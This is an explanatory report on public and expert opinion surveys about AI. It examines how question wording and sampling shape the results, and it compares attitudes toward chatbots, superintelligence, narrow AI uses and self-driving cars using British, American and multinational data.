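# Public and expert opinion on self-driving cars, chatbots and superintelligence, and on whether advanced AI is adequately planned for

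## What these surveys measure, and the terms they use

Public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) asks people what they expect from AI, what they fear from it and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Most of this research is recent. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, and over half of the surveys in that database date from 2022 or 2023. They warn that "AI is not just one thing". Some pollsters ask about AI as a whole, while others ask about one AI use, meaning a specific application such as reading cancer scans or driving a car. Support varies widely from one use to the next.

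### Cars, chatbots and superintelligence

A self-driving car steers, brakes and navigates without a human driver. It is a narrow product, built for a single kind of task. Companies run robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel, in a number of cities. Driver assistance is more limited and far more common. It covers features such as automatic braking, which help a human driver who stays responsible.

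A chatbot answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. Chatbots have been in wide use since late 2022. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text how to answer questions and write. LLMs are general systems, able to do many kinds of task, which makes chatbots hard to classify. For example, a company may sell a companion chatbot, which offers friendship, romance or emotional support, as a product with one purpose, even though the underlying model could also write software.

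Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It does not exist yet, though Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it is coming soon. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that developers define the term in slightly different ways but usually mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Survey respondents may have ridden in a robotaxi or used a chatbot, but they can judge superintelligence only from descriptions, often written by the pollster.

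### Worry, rules and readiness

Poll reports often merge three questions: how worried people are, what rules they want, and whether they think current preparations are adequate. The third is a judgement of readiness, which covers laws, institutions and company plans.

Suppose a retired nurse named Ruth tells a pollster that she worries "only a little" about AI, because her bad hip and her grandson's search for work concern her more. She still wants a federal agency to approve new AI models before companies release them, as it does with medicines, which never worried her much either. But she doubts the government is ready to do that job. A headline could accurately describe her as calm about AI, as a supporter of regulation or as a critic of the government. Her neighbour might worry a great deal about AI and still oppose new rules, because he trusts officials even less than he trusts the companies.

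Real samples split in the same way. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group updated until January 2024, includes two examples from April 2023. The think tank Rethink Priorities found that 70% of Americans favoured a federal regulator for AI, while 71% worried about AI's effects on their daily life "only a little bit" or "not at all". If everyone answered both questions, at least 41% held both views, since the two figures add up to 141%. Fox News found that 76% of registered voters called federal regulation very or somewhat important, but only 39% had a great deal of or some confidence that the government could do it properly. These percentages are more than three years old and are weak evidence of current opinion. The gaps between them are more useful, because they show that support for regulation could not have been reliably inferred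 from worry about AI, nor confidence in the regulator from support for regulation.

Some questions don't fit neatly into one category. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% chose "too fast". Some of them may have been thinking of jobs, and others of how slowly Congress acts. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) combines a question about harm with a finding about policy, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling artificial intelligence?* (2026) is closer to a question about readiness, though many people will answer it according to what they think of the president.

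None of the three answers reliably predicts behaviour either. Dreksler and colleagues cite research in which people were consistently less willing to use a range of autonomous AI applications themselves than to support them as policy.

### Who answers, and how precise the figures are

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, for example by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel, which is cheaper, is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. The pollster weights their answers to resemble the population. If people over 65 make up 25% of the country but 15% of the respondents, each of them counts as 1.67 people. This corrects the age balance but not the effect of whatever led people to join an online panel. That may include comfort with computers, which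 could plausibly affect views of AI.

Probability samples are rare in this field. Among 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used one, 39% used online samples with quotas or weights, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. They cite a Pew Research Center finding that 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers, which tend to be positive. When the pollster Ipsos asked about a fictitious political candidate in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about the candidate. A finding that 5% of people hold a startling view of AI is therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

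The margin of error describes how far a random sample is likely to stray from the population by chance. At the usual 95% confidence level it is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. With n = 1,000 and p = 50%, the fraction is 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.00025, its square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031. The margin is 3.1 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from 46.9% to 53.1%. If the pollster repeated the whole survey many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true figure. Subgroups are much less precise: for 250 people within that sample, the margin doubles to 6.2 points.

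The margin-of-error formula assumes a random draw, and a large number of answers does not make up for the lack of one. In September 2026 President Donald Trump asked followers on his platform, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" as a new name for AI, with no option to keep the old one. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The formula gives a margin of about 0.4 points for those numbers, but that margin is meaningless because the voters were Trump's own followers and chose to take part.

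Respectable polls can differ by more than sampling error explains. In June and July 2023, three organisations asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the AI Impacts list, 55% agreed in YouGov's poll, 59% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 70% in the poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution. Sampling error could explain about four points of the 15-point gap between YouGov and the institute. The rest has several possible causes, including that the institute interviewed voters rather than all adults and that the surrounding questions differed.

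### How the form of a question moves the answer

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated policies. In July 2023, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll asked voters whether the country needed more or less regulation of AI, and 79% said more and 21% said less. The figures add up to 100%, so people with no opinion were counted on one side or the other. Only 11% of the questions in the database Dreksler and colleagues used offer a "don't know" option.

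Offering a middle option can change a survey's results considerably. When the polling firm Public First let Americans choose between accelerating AI development, slowing it and keeping roughly the same pace, 33% wanted to slow it and 39% to keep the pace. Four months later, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between slowing down and moving faster, and 72% chose to slow down. Some of the difference may come from a real change in opinion or from the use of different pollsters, but much of it probably comes from people who were content with the present pace and couldn't choose it in the second poll. A forced choice is useful for finding out which way people lean when they must give something up, but it is a bad way to count how many hold a firm position.

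Agree-disagree statements have a different weakness. Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, found that 91% of respondents in the United States and Europe agreed that AI "requires careful management", while 3% disagreed. Hardly anyone would favour careless management, so the statement reveals little about how people's views differ. Agree-disagree statements are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 60% of one half agree that the government should slow AI down, and 55% of the other half agree that it should not, the two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15 points of agreement are due to the question format.

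Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, may explain why two 2023 polls on jobs differed. In April, 39% of respondents agreed with an Ipsos statement that AI would create enough new jobs and opportunities to make up for those lost. Six weeks later, YouGov asked whether AI would raise or lower the number of jobs. 12% expected a rise and 14% no effect, so 26% expected no net loss. Text placed before a question can also affect the answers. In April 2023, YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause on some AI development among people who had just read a message in favour of one. A follow-up with modified questions found 58% support.

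A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems because respondents choose between proposals instead of agreeing or disagreeing with statements. To learn which parts of an AI law people care about, a researcher might vary who enforces the rules, whether companies must pass a safety test before release, and how much prices would rise. A computer combines these features at random into proposals, and each respondent sees two side by side and picks one. If proposals with the safety test win 58% of the time and those without it win 42%, the test raises a proposal's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over the other features. The method ranks the features of a law well, but is much worse at showing how many people would back a particular bill.

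### One word for several technologies

Survey answers can depend on which term the question uses for the technology. "AI" covers everything from a spam filter to superintelligence. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most tasks, though specialists disagree about where the line falls. "Superhuman AI" and "superintelligence" mean systems at or beyond the level of the best humans. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2018 survey in which replacing "AI" with "robots" made little difference to which applications people said used the technology. But support was lower that year when the question named a more capable system. GovAI found 41% of Americans in favour of developing AI and 22% against. For "high-level machine intelligence", which the researchers defined as machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant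 tasks, support was 31% and opposition 27%. Support was 10 points lower and opposition only 5 points higher, so a good part of the shift was into neutrality or uncertainty.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which complicates the terminology further by directing US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in new official documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. Statutes and earlier documents keep the old term for now, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, is to propose a new definition to Congress. Technology executives signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House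 on the same day as the order.

Under that definition, a robotaxi's software and a spam filter are both Super Intelligence. But the word was already in use for one particular type of AI. Less than a week earlier, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan by progressive members of Congress to prohibit that type. The government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, promotes "SI literacy" for schoolchildren. A voter who follows both stories loosely could think that the technology Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban is the same one the White House wants schools to teach.

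Usage has not settled. Giella found State Department and Energy Department pages that mix the two terms, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". This makes it harder for pollsters to compare answers over time. An American asked about superintelligence in 2025 had probably met the word, if at all, as the name of something far beyond present systems, while one asked in December 2026 may have heard the president use it for chatbots. Printing a definition above the question helps, but the definition can itself bias the answers. The single word "superintelligence" keeps the developers' meaning, and the capitalised two-word form is the administration's name for all AI.

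### The claim about narrow and general AI

Survey evidence is mixed on the common view that people tolerate narrow products, such as robotaxis, but are alarmed by general systems and want superintelligence stopped. GovAI's 2018 figures fit this view mildly. A large British survey of eight AI uses does not, since it found more concern about driverless cars than about any of the other seven.

The summary also combines two separate questions, since "permissive" describes the rules people want and "alarmed" describes how worried they are. Comparing a poll on rules for cars with a poll on fear of superintelligence could therefore seem to confirm the summary even if respondents were just as afraid of the cars. A fair test would ask the same people the same question about both technologies, with the same answer options.

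## Eight uses of AI compared in one survey

In the autumn of 2024, two British research bodies asked 3,513 people how beneficial each of eight AI uses would be and, separately, how much each use concerned them. Seven of the uses were narrow products, and the other was the large language model, a general system. The survey is close to a fair test of the claim about narrow and general AI, but it has a large gap because it did not include superintelligence.

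### The sample and the questions

The survey was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute published the results in March 2025 in *How do people feel about AI?*. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) did the fieldwork between 25 October and 24 November 2024 on its probability panel. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the panel's members come from random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey.

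NatCen invited 5,650 panel members and 3,513 (62%) took part. That rate doesn't count people who had declined to join the panel. Most people answered online, but 222 answered by telephone because they don't use the internet or preferred to talk. An online opt-in panel would have missed many of them. A simple random sample of 3,513 would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and weighting makes it somewhat wider.

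The researchers recruited extra people from groups that surveys tend to miss. The sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with few digital skills, 433 Asian respondents and 198 Black respondents. The researchers then weighted the results to match each group's share of the population. Because there were only 198 Black respondents, the margin of error for that group is about seven points on most questions.

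Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI as the use of computers for complex tasks "commonly thought to require human reasoning and logic". They also read that AI systems usually analyse large amounts of data, sometimes act without human direction, and can generate text, images, music or video. This definition is broad enough to cover almost anything sold as AI. The descriptions of each use were more specific. For example, respondents read that private companies usually develop mental health chatbots, which can respond to the emotions a user expresses.

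Four of the uses assess or identify people: facial recognition in policing, estimating cancer risk from a scan, deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits, and predicting whether someone will repay a loan. Mental health chatbots and general-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT hold conversations. The other two uses are driverless cars and robotic care assistants that do physical tasks in places such as hospitals and nursing homes. Every respondent saw all eight uses, so differences between the rows below cannot come from different people answering.

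| AI use | Beneficial | Concerned | Net benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 1.17 |
| Cancer risk from a scan | 86% | – | 1.34 |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Loan repayment risk | – | – | above 0 |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | −0.07 |
| Welfare eligibility | 47% | 59% | below 0 |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | below 0 |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | −0.56 |

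The percentages combine "very" and "fairly" answers. Dashes mark percentages missing from the institute's written findings, which are those for concern about cancer scans and for both loan questions. For three of the scores, the findings give only whether the score is positive or negative.

Driverless cars caused the most concern, 12 points ahead of mental health chatbots. Fewer people expected any benefit from the chatbots than from any other use. The British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, also found optimism about AI in healthcare and crime prevention, along with worry about misinformation and jobs.

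People can be concerned about a product without being against it. The percentages of the public who called facial recognition beneficial and who said it concerned them add up to 130%, so at least 30% must have said both. That is more than three quarters of everyone who was concerned. For driverless cars, at least 20% must have said both.

### How the net benefit score works

The last column of the table combines each person's two answers. "Very" counts as 3, "fairly" as 2, "not very" as 1 and "not at all" as 0. The researchers subtract each person's concern score from their benefit score, then average the differences over everyone who gave both answers. The average can range from −3 to +3.

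Suppose three people rate driverless cars. Aisha thinks they would be fairly beneficial (2) and is very concerned (3), so her score is −1. Tom thinks they would be very beneficial (3) and is not very concerned (1), so he scores +2. Joan sees no benefit (0) and is fairly concerned (2), so she scores −2. The average is −1 / 3, or about −0.33. Two of the three called the cars beneficial and two were concerned, so the percentages are equal. The average is negative because the score also counts how strongly each person feels.

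This scoring treats the step from "not very" to "fairly" as equal to the step from "fairly" to "very", a convention that may not match how people use the words. It also leaves out people who have no view. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, reanalysed the data by political outlook. Among the 1,081 respondents with the most authoritarian outlook, 1,034 had a score for facial recognition but only 779 had one for LLMs, presumably because most of the others answered "don't know". The 0.38 for LLMs therefore describes only people who had formed an opinion of them, and in late 2024 many people had not.

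### What people expected to go well or badly

Respondents also chose specific benefits and worries from a list for each use. The benefits they chose most often were speed and efficiency. For cancer scans, 85% chose earlier detection, and for facial recognition, 89% chose finding wanted or missing people faster. The common worries were less dramatic than those in much of the public debate about AI. For cancer scans, for example, 64% worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the software and neglect their own judgement.

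Among the public, 69% thought driverless cars would not always work, and 66% thought it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. A smaller share, 42%, expected the cars to cause more accidents than human drivers do, and 34% expected them to cause fewer. The most popular benefit, at 63%, was easier travel for disabled people and others who have difficulty driving.

People worried most about losing human contact where AI would do caring work. For robotic care assistants, 82% chose this worry, the highest figure for any worry across the eight uses, and 68% chose it for mental health chatbots. For LLMs, the most common worry was that users' own problem-solving or critical thinking would decline (66%), followed by bias (50%) and offensive or harmful content (47%).

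Views also differed widely between groups. Facial recognition concerned 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public overall, and the 18-point gap between Black respondents and the public is much too large to be due to the small sample. But 80% of both Black and Asian respondents called LLMs beneficial, compared with 63% overall. People with few digital skills were less likely than average to see a benefit in LLMs (41%) and also less likely to be concerned about them (38%), though their low concern may simply mean that they had given the technology little thought.

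Awareness doesn't explain the ranking. The two best-known uses were driverless cars, which 93% of respondents had heard of and which caused the most concern, and facial recognition in policing, which 90% had heard of and which was among the most popular. Only 18% had heard of AI for assessing welfare claims, but 59% were concerned about it after reading a description.

### How much had changed since 2022

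The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran an earlier wave of the survey in November and December 2022, asking 4,010 adults in Great Britain about 17 uses of AI, six of which they repeated two years later. They published the results in 2023 as *How do people feel about AI?*, a title they reused for the later report. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, so the first wave mostly records opinion from before the chatbot boom.

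By the institute's count, benefit outweighed concern for five of the six repeated uses in 2022 (all except driverless cars), but for only three in 2024 (cancer scans, facial recognition and loan repayment). The drop from five to three makes the change look slightly bigger than it was. Welfare eligibility was one of the five, but it scored only 0.04 in 2022, and the first report called it evenly balanced. Robotic care assistants fell only slightly below zero, to −0.07.

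Concern changed more than perceived benefit, which stayed about the same except for facial recognition, where it rose from 86% to 91%. Concern about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59%, the largest increase NatCen reports. Concern about driverless cars was already 72% in 2022 and rose to 75%.

The organisations behind the survey disagree about whether that last change counts as a rise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that concern increased across all six repeated uses. NatCen counts five, leaving out driverless cars. Sampling error may be the reason. In 2022 only about half the respondents answered the questions on driverless cars, because the others were asked about autonomous weapons instead. With roughly 2,000 answers in one wave and 3,513 in the other, the margin of error on the difference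 is about 2.4 points before allowing for weighting, so a three-point rise is borderline.

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that comparisons between the waves are "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence". Only the second wave covered Northern Ireland. The researchers surveyed different people each time and oversampled particular groups in 2024. They also changed panel provider, rewrote the definition of AI to mention generated content, and changed the milder positive answer from "somewhat" to "fairly". Any of these differences could shift a figure by a few points. They are a less convincing explanation for the 15-point change on welfare, though the survey cannot show what caused it.

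### Politics mattered less than the product

Sippy and colleagues placed respondents on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, and compared the third of the sample at each end of each scale. An authoritarian outlook here means putting more weight on social order and security.

Political differences were largest over uses in policing and welfare. Facial recognition scored 0.8 on the left and 1.5 on the right, and 0.7 among libertarians and 1.6 among authoritarians. AI for welfare eligibility scored −0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Opinions of LLMs hardly differed, at 0.3 on the left and 0.4 on the right. Driverless cars scored −0.7 on both the left and the right, and were the only use the right did not rate more favourably than the left. Authoritarians disliked them more than libertarians did, at −0.9 against −0.4.

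These gaps among British adults in 2024 were smaller than the gaps between uses of AI. Among left-wing respondents alone, scores ranged two points, from 1.3 for cancer scans to −0.7 for driverless cars and mental health chatbots. The largest political gap for any single use was 0.9. Sippy and colleagues found that political outlook, ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education together accounted for 16% of the variation in opinion on facial recognition and about 1% on mental health chatbots.

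The political groups were even closer on rules. When the researchers listed measures that might make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% in 2022. The figure was 76% among people on the left and 70% among those on the right. NatCen's page summarises this as 72% who "support laws regulating AI use", which overstates the result, because someone can find a law reassuring without having decided that Parliament should pass it. In a separate question, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of a harmful AI product, which few people would object to in principle.

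### What the results mean for the claim about narrow products

At 47%, concern about LLMs was lower than for driverless cars, mental health chatbots, welfare decisions or robotic care assistants, all of which have a single kind of job. If people were relaxed about narrow products and alarmed by general systems, LLMs should have caused more concern than these uses.

A company can build a mental health chatbot on an LLM, but respondents viewed the two differently. For LLMs, which have many purposes, 63% saw a benefit and 47% were concerned. For mental health chatbots, which have one sensitive purpose, 36% saw a benefit and 63% were concerned. The institute warns that respondents may not have known the two were related, so the comparison shows how they reacted to two descriptions and doesn't show what they think of the underlying model.

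The first wave had already shown that the label "narrow" is a poor predictor of how people view a use of AI. Its 17 uses included robotic vacuum cleaners and autonomous weapons, each built for one job. Benefit outweighed concern for ten of the 17, concern outweighed benefit for five, and two were about even. Concern was highest for driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%).

The survey included no questions about superintelligence or about any system that could outperform people across most tasks. It therefore can't rule out one possible defence of the claim, which is that ChatGPT in 2024 was never what frightened people about general AI, and that alarm begins with systems more capable than humans. The list of worries about LLMs also omitted losing control of AI, so a respondent who feared that would have had to tick "something else", as 5% did for one reason or another.

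The survey also had no question on whether the law should allow each use, and the 88% who wanted a power to stop harmful products were answering about AI products in general. The data therefore don't show whether the British are permissive about any of the eight uses.

The row for LLMs is probably the most out of date. In late 2024, 40% of respondents had used an LLM for at least one task on a list. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the government's science department, DSIT, found that 51% of adults in North East England, the region with the lowest figure, were using generative AI. The two surveys define use differently, but familiarity has clearly grown. This could have made people more comfortable with LLMs or given them more specific complaints.

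### Earlier comparisons from the United States

Researchers had been ranking AI problems for some years by then. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran GovAI's 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults and published it as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked about support for AI, and also drew up 13 governance challenges and showed each respondent five, chosen at random. Respondents estimated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage it.

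On average, people considered all 13 challenges important. Surveillance, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest on both measures. The safety of self-driving cars came in a middle group, alongside making sure that AI systems' values match human ones. Respondents treated these two much alike, although the first is about a narrow product and the second is mostly about advanced general systems. The survey took place well before most people had used a chatbot, so the ranking is useful mainly as history.

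Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 690 local officials in the United States for *What Influences Attitudes About Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2021). Such officials make many of the practical decisions about which technologies their communities adopt. They were more supportive of autonomous vehicles than of autonomous surgery, and support for the vehicles was higher among those who had used ride-hailing apps.

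The officials ranked cars ahead of medicine and the British respondents did the reverse, but the medical uses in the two surveys are hardly comparable. When AI reads a scan, a doctor still decides what to do next, while an autonomous surgeon replaces the doctor at the most dangerous moment. The respondents also differed, since the officials were Americans in elected or appointed office. Together the surveys are a reason to distrust summaries such as "people like AI in healthcare", as even the British respondents liked cancer detection but disliked mental health chatbots.

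### An experiment on rules in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) made people choose between competing kinds of regulation for different uses of AI, which none of the surveys above did. It used a conjoint experiment on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The fieldwork took place in December 2025, and the paper was published in July 2026. Respondents came from online panels with quotas for age, gender and education, which is weaker sampling than the British survey's.

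Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied at national or international level. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

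People chose about 56% of the proposals with a safety purpose and 44% of those with an innovation purpose. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times the effect of who wrote the rules or whether they were international. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide between them. Leaving those pairs out raises the gap to 12 / 0.57, or about 21 points, which means that people chose safety about 60% of the time when it was paired with innovation.

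The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if there were no real preference). Few Indians with little education had joined the panel, so the survey's weights counted some respondents in India as 17 people each. Without weights, the preference becomes significant in both China and India.

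Online respondents do not always read carefully, so Lundgren and Tallberg included a difficult attention check, which only about 61% passed. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers are unlikely to have produced the result. Respondents also chose the first proposal about 56% of the time, but the order was random, so this habit did not favour either purpose.

The preference for safety was about the same in all three fields, whereas in the British results opinion changed a great deal from one use to the next. The two findings are compatible, because someone can think that facial recognition catches criminals and still want the rules for it to put safety first. People's worry seems to depend much more on the product than their preference for safety-minded rules does. However, the experiment asked about whole fields, and a question about "AI in policing"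 may hide differences between, say, facial recognition and software that writes up crime reports. It also didn't cover superintelligence.

There is some reason to think the similarity is genuine. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the order of the fields and found that the preference for safety did not depend on whether a field came first, second or third. This suggests that respondents were not just repeating a habit formed on the first set of proposals. The wording is a more serious problem. "People's safety against AI harms" is an attractive phrase, and the proposals did not mention the higher prices, lost jobs or delayed products that safety might bring.

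Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' approaches do not match what citizens want, and that the American emphasis on innovation fits public preferences least well. That seems right about the general direction, though choosing between two short phrases is not the same as judging a country's policy. The field did affect who respondents thought should write the rules. They preferred government authorities for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and technology firms for the workplace.

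## Self-driving cars and robotaxis

Most people still don't want to ride in a self-driving car. Pollsters have asked about these cars for much longer than about chatbots. In the British survey of eight uses of AI, conducted in late 2024, 75% of respondents were concerned about self-driving cars. Robotaxis have since become common in several American cities, where the best-known operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. Researchers can now compare the views of people who have ridden in robotaxis with those of people who have only heard of them, and can compare beliefs about their safety with their crash record.

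### The AAA survey since 2016

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed drivers about self-driving vehicles since 2016. Automotive Fleet reported that three in four drivers in the first survey were afraid to ride in one. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that the share who were afraid later rose from 63% to 73%. Two months before that article appeared, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. AAA has since changed its method, and according to AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*, only the figures from 2021 onwards are comparable with each other.

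| Year | Afraid | Unsure | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The first three rows come from Motor1's *Majority of Drivers Are Afraid of Autonomous Cars, Study Says*, and the last comes from InsideEVs. The 23% for 2023 was calculated as the remainder. AAA released the 2025 figures in February 2025, so they are nearly two years old.

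Fear rose by 13 points in a single year and has fallen by only seven since. Even the improvement in 2025, a four-point rise in trust and a five-point fall in fear, is uncertain. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 888 respondents, about a third wider than the simple formula would produce. If the 2024 sample was of similar size and quality, the margin is 3.9 points for the change in trust and about six for the change in fear. The rise in trust only just exceeds its margin, and the fall in fear is within its margin.

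Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering research, blamed the earlier rise in fear on "numerous and well-publicized incidents" involving vehicle technology. His explanation is plausible, but AAA's survey questions don't test it.

### Why drivers want assistance but not replacement

Many of these drivers like technology that helps them drive. In 2025, 78% wanted carmakers to prioritize better safety systems, while 13% wanted them to prioritize self-driving, down from 18% in 2022. eDriving reports that 64% would definitely or probably want automatic emergency braking. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that interest in lane-keeping and reverse braking had also stayed high in 2024, when 66% were afraid of full automation.

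Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is Level 2, despite its confusing name. At Level 5, the car can drive itself anywhere. AAA's research foundation combined seven years of surveys that asked about these levels. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences shifted towards Level 2 over the period. The most common worry at every level was a system malfunction.

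So drivers expect assistance systems to fail too. They probably see robotaxis differently because of what happens after a failure. If automatic braking misses a stopped lorry, the driver can still brake, whereas a passenger in the back seat of a robotaxi can't.

Other surveys fit this explanation. They show people worrying about situations the software can't handle. Three in four Americans in a large 2026 survey wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong, and Londoners' most common concern about robotaxis is how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations.

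Experience with the technology may also affect trust. In AAA's first survey, drivers whose own cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust the technology than drivers without them. For example, if 20% of drivers without such features trusted it, 35% of drivers with them would. But people who distrust the technology are less likely to buy a car that has it, so the gap may have existed before the drivers bought their cars.

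Public attitudes to self-driving trains differ from attitudes to self-driving cars. Zhang and colleagues found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars fell. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. Londoners already have experience of driverless trains, since the Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987. Trains also run on their own tracks, which they don't share with cyclists.

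### Riding, sharing the road, safety and permission

Opinion about self-driving cars includes four separate attitudes: willingness to ride in them, comfort sharing the road with them, belief that they are or will be safe, and support for allowing them. For example, someone might be willing to ride in a robotaxi and still think the company should have to pass a safety test before operating.

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers all four in one survey. The firm questioned 1,112 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel between 1 and 5 May, and the margin of error is 3.9 points.

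| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Want to ride in a driverless car | 32% | 55% |
| Feel safe driving in a city with driverless cars | 31% | 58% |
| Feel safe walking in a city with driverless cars | 27% | 62% |
| Safer to ride in now: driverless car or average human driver | 7% | 65% |
| Safer to ride in 50 years from now | 30% | 34% |
| Allow driverless taxis in own city or town | 31% | 51% |

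In the two safety comparisons, "favourable" means choosing the driverless car. A further 4% had already ridden in one, and most of the other missing answers are "not sure".

The reluctance to ride also appears outside the opt-in panel. In February, the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random, asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable. The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey asked 8,567 adults in February and March about riding alone in a self-driving car. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report that 24.7% would be comfortable, which is close to Pew's figure, though the answer scales differ. Only 16.1% would be comfortable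 sharing the ride with strangers, but part of that reluctance is presumably unrelated to the software.

British people seem at least as wary. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found this year that Britons were the most uneasy about driverless cars, at 73%. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) covers 29 countries, not including Britain, and puts average discomfort at 57%, counting anyone who chose 0 to 3 on an 11-point comfort scale as uncomfortable. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and people in the United States were less comfortable. But for the uses of AI studied, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and most of the rest was between people in the same country. The US fieldwork dates from 2024, before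 many Americans had seen a robotaxi.

Even people who never ride in self-driving cars have to share the road with them. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 24.5% would be comfortable driving alongside a self-driving car and 22.0% walking or cycling near one, about the same as for riding alone in one. As a baseline, YouGov also asked how safe people would feel without driverless cars. With a human at the wheel, 81% would feel safe as passengers, 52 points more than in a driverless car. The share who would feel safe driving was 38 points higher in a city without driverless cars than in a city with them, and the gap was the same for walking. People therefore lose the most confidence when riding in a driverless car, but they also feel less safe driving or walking near one.

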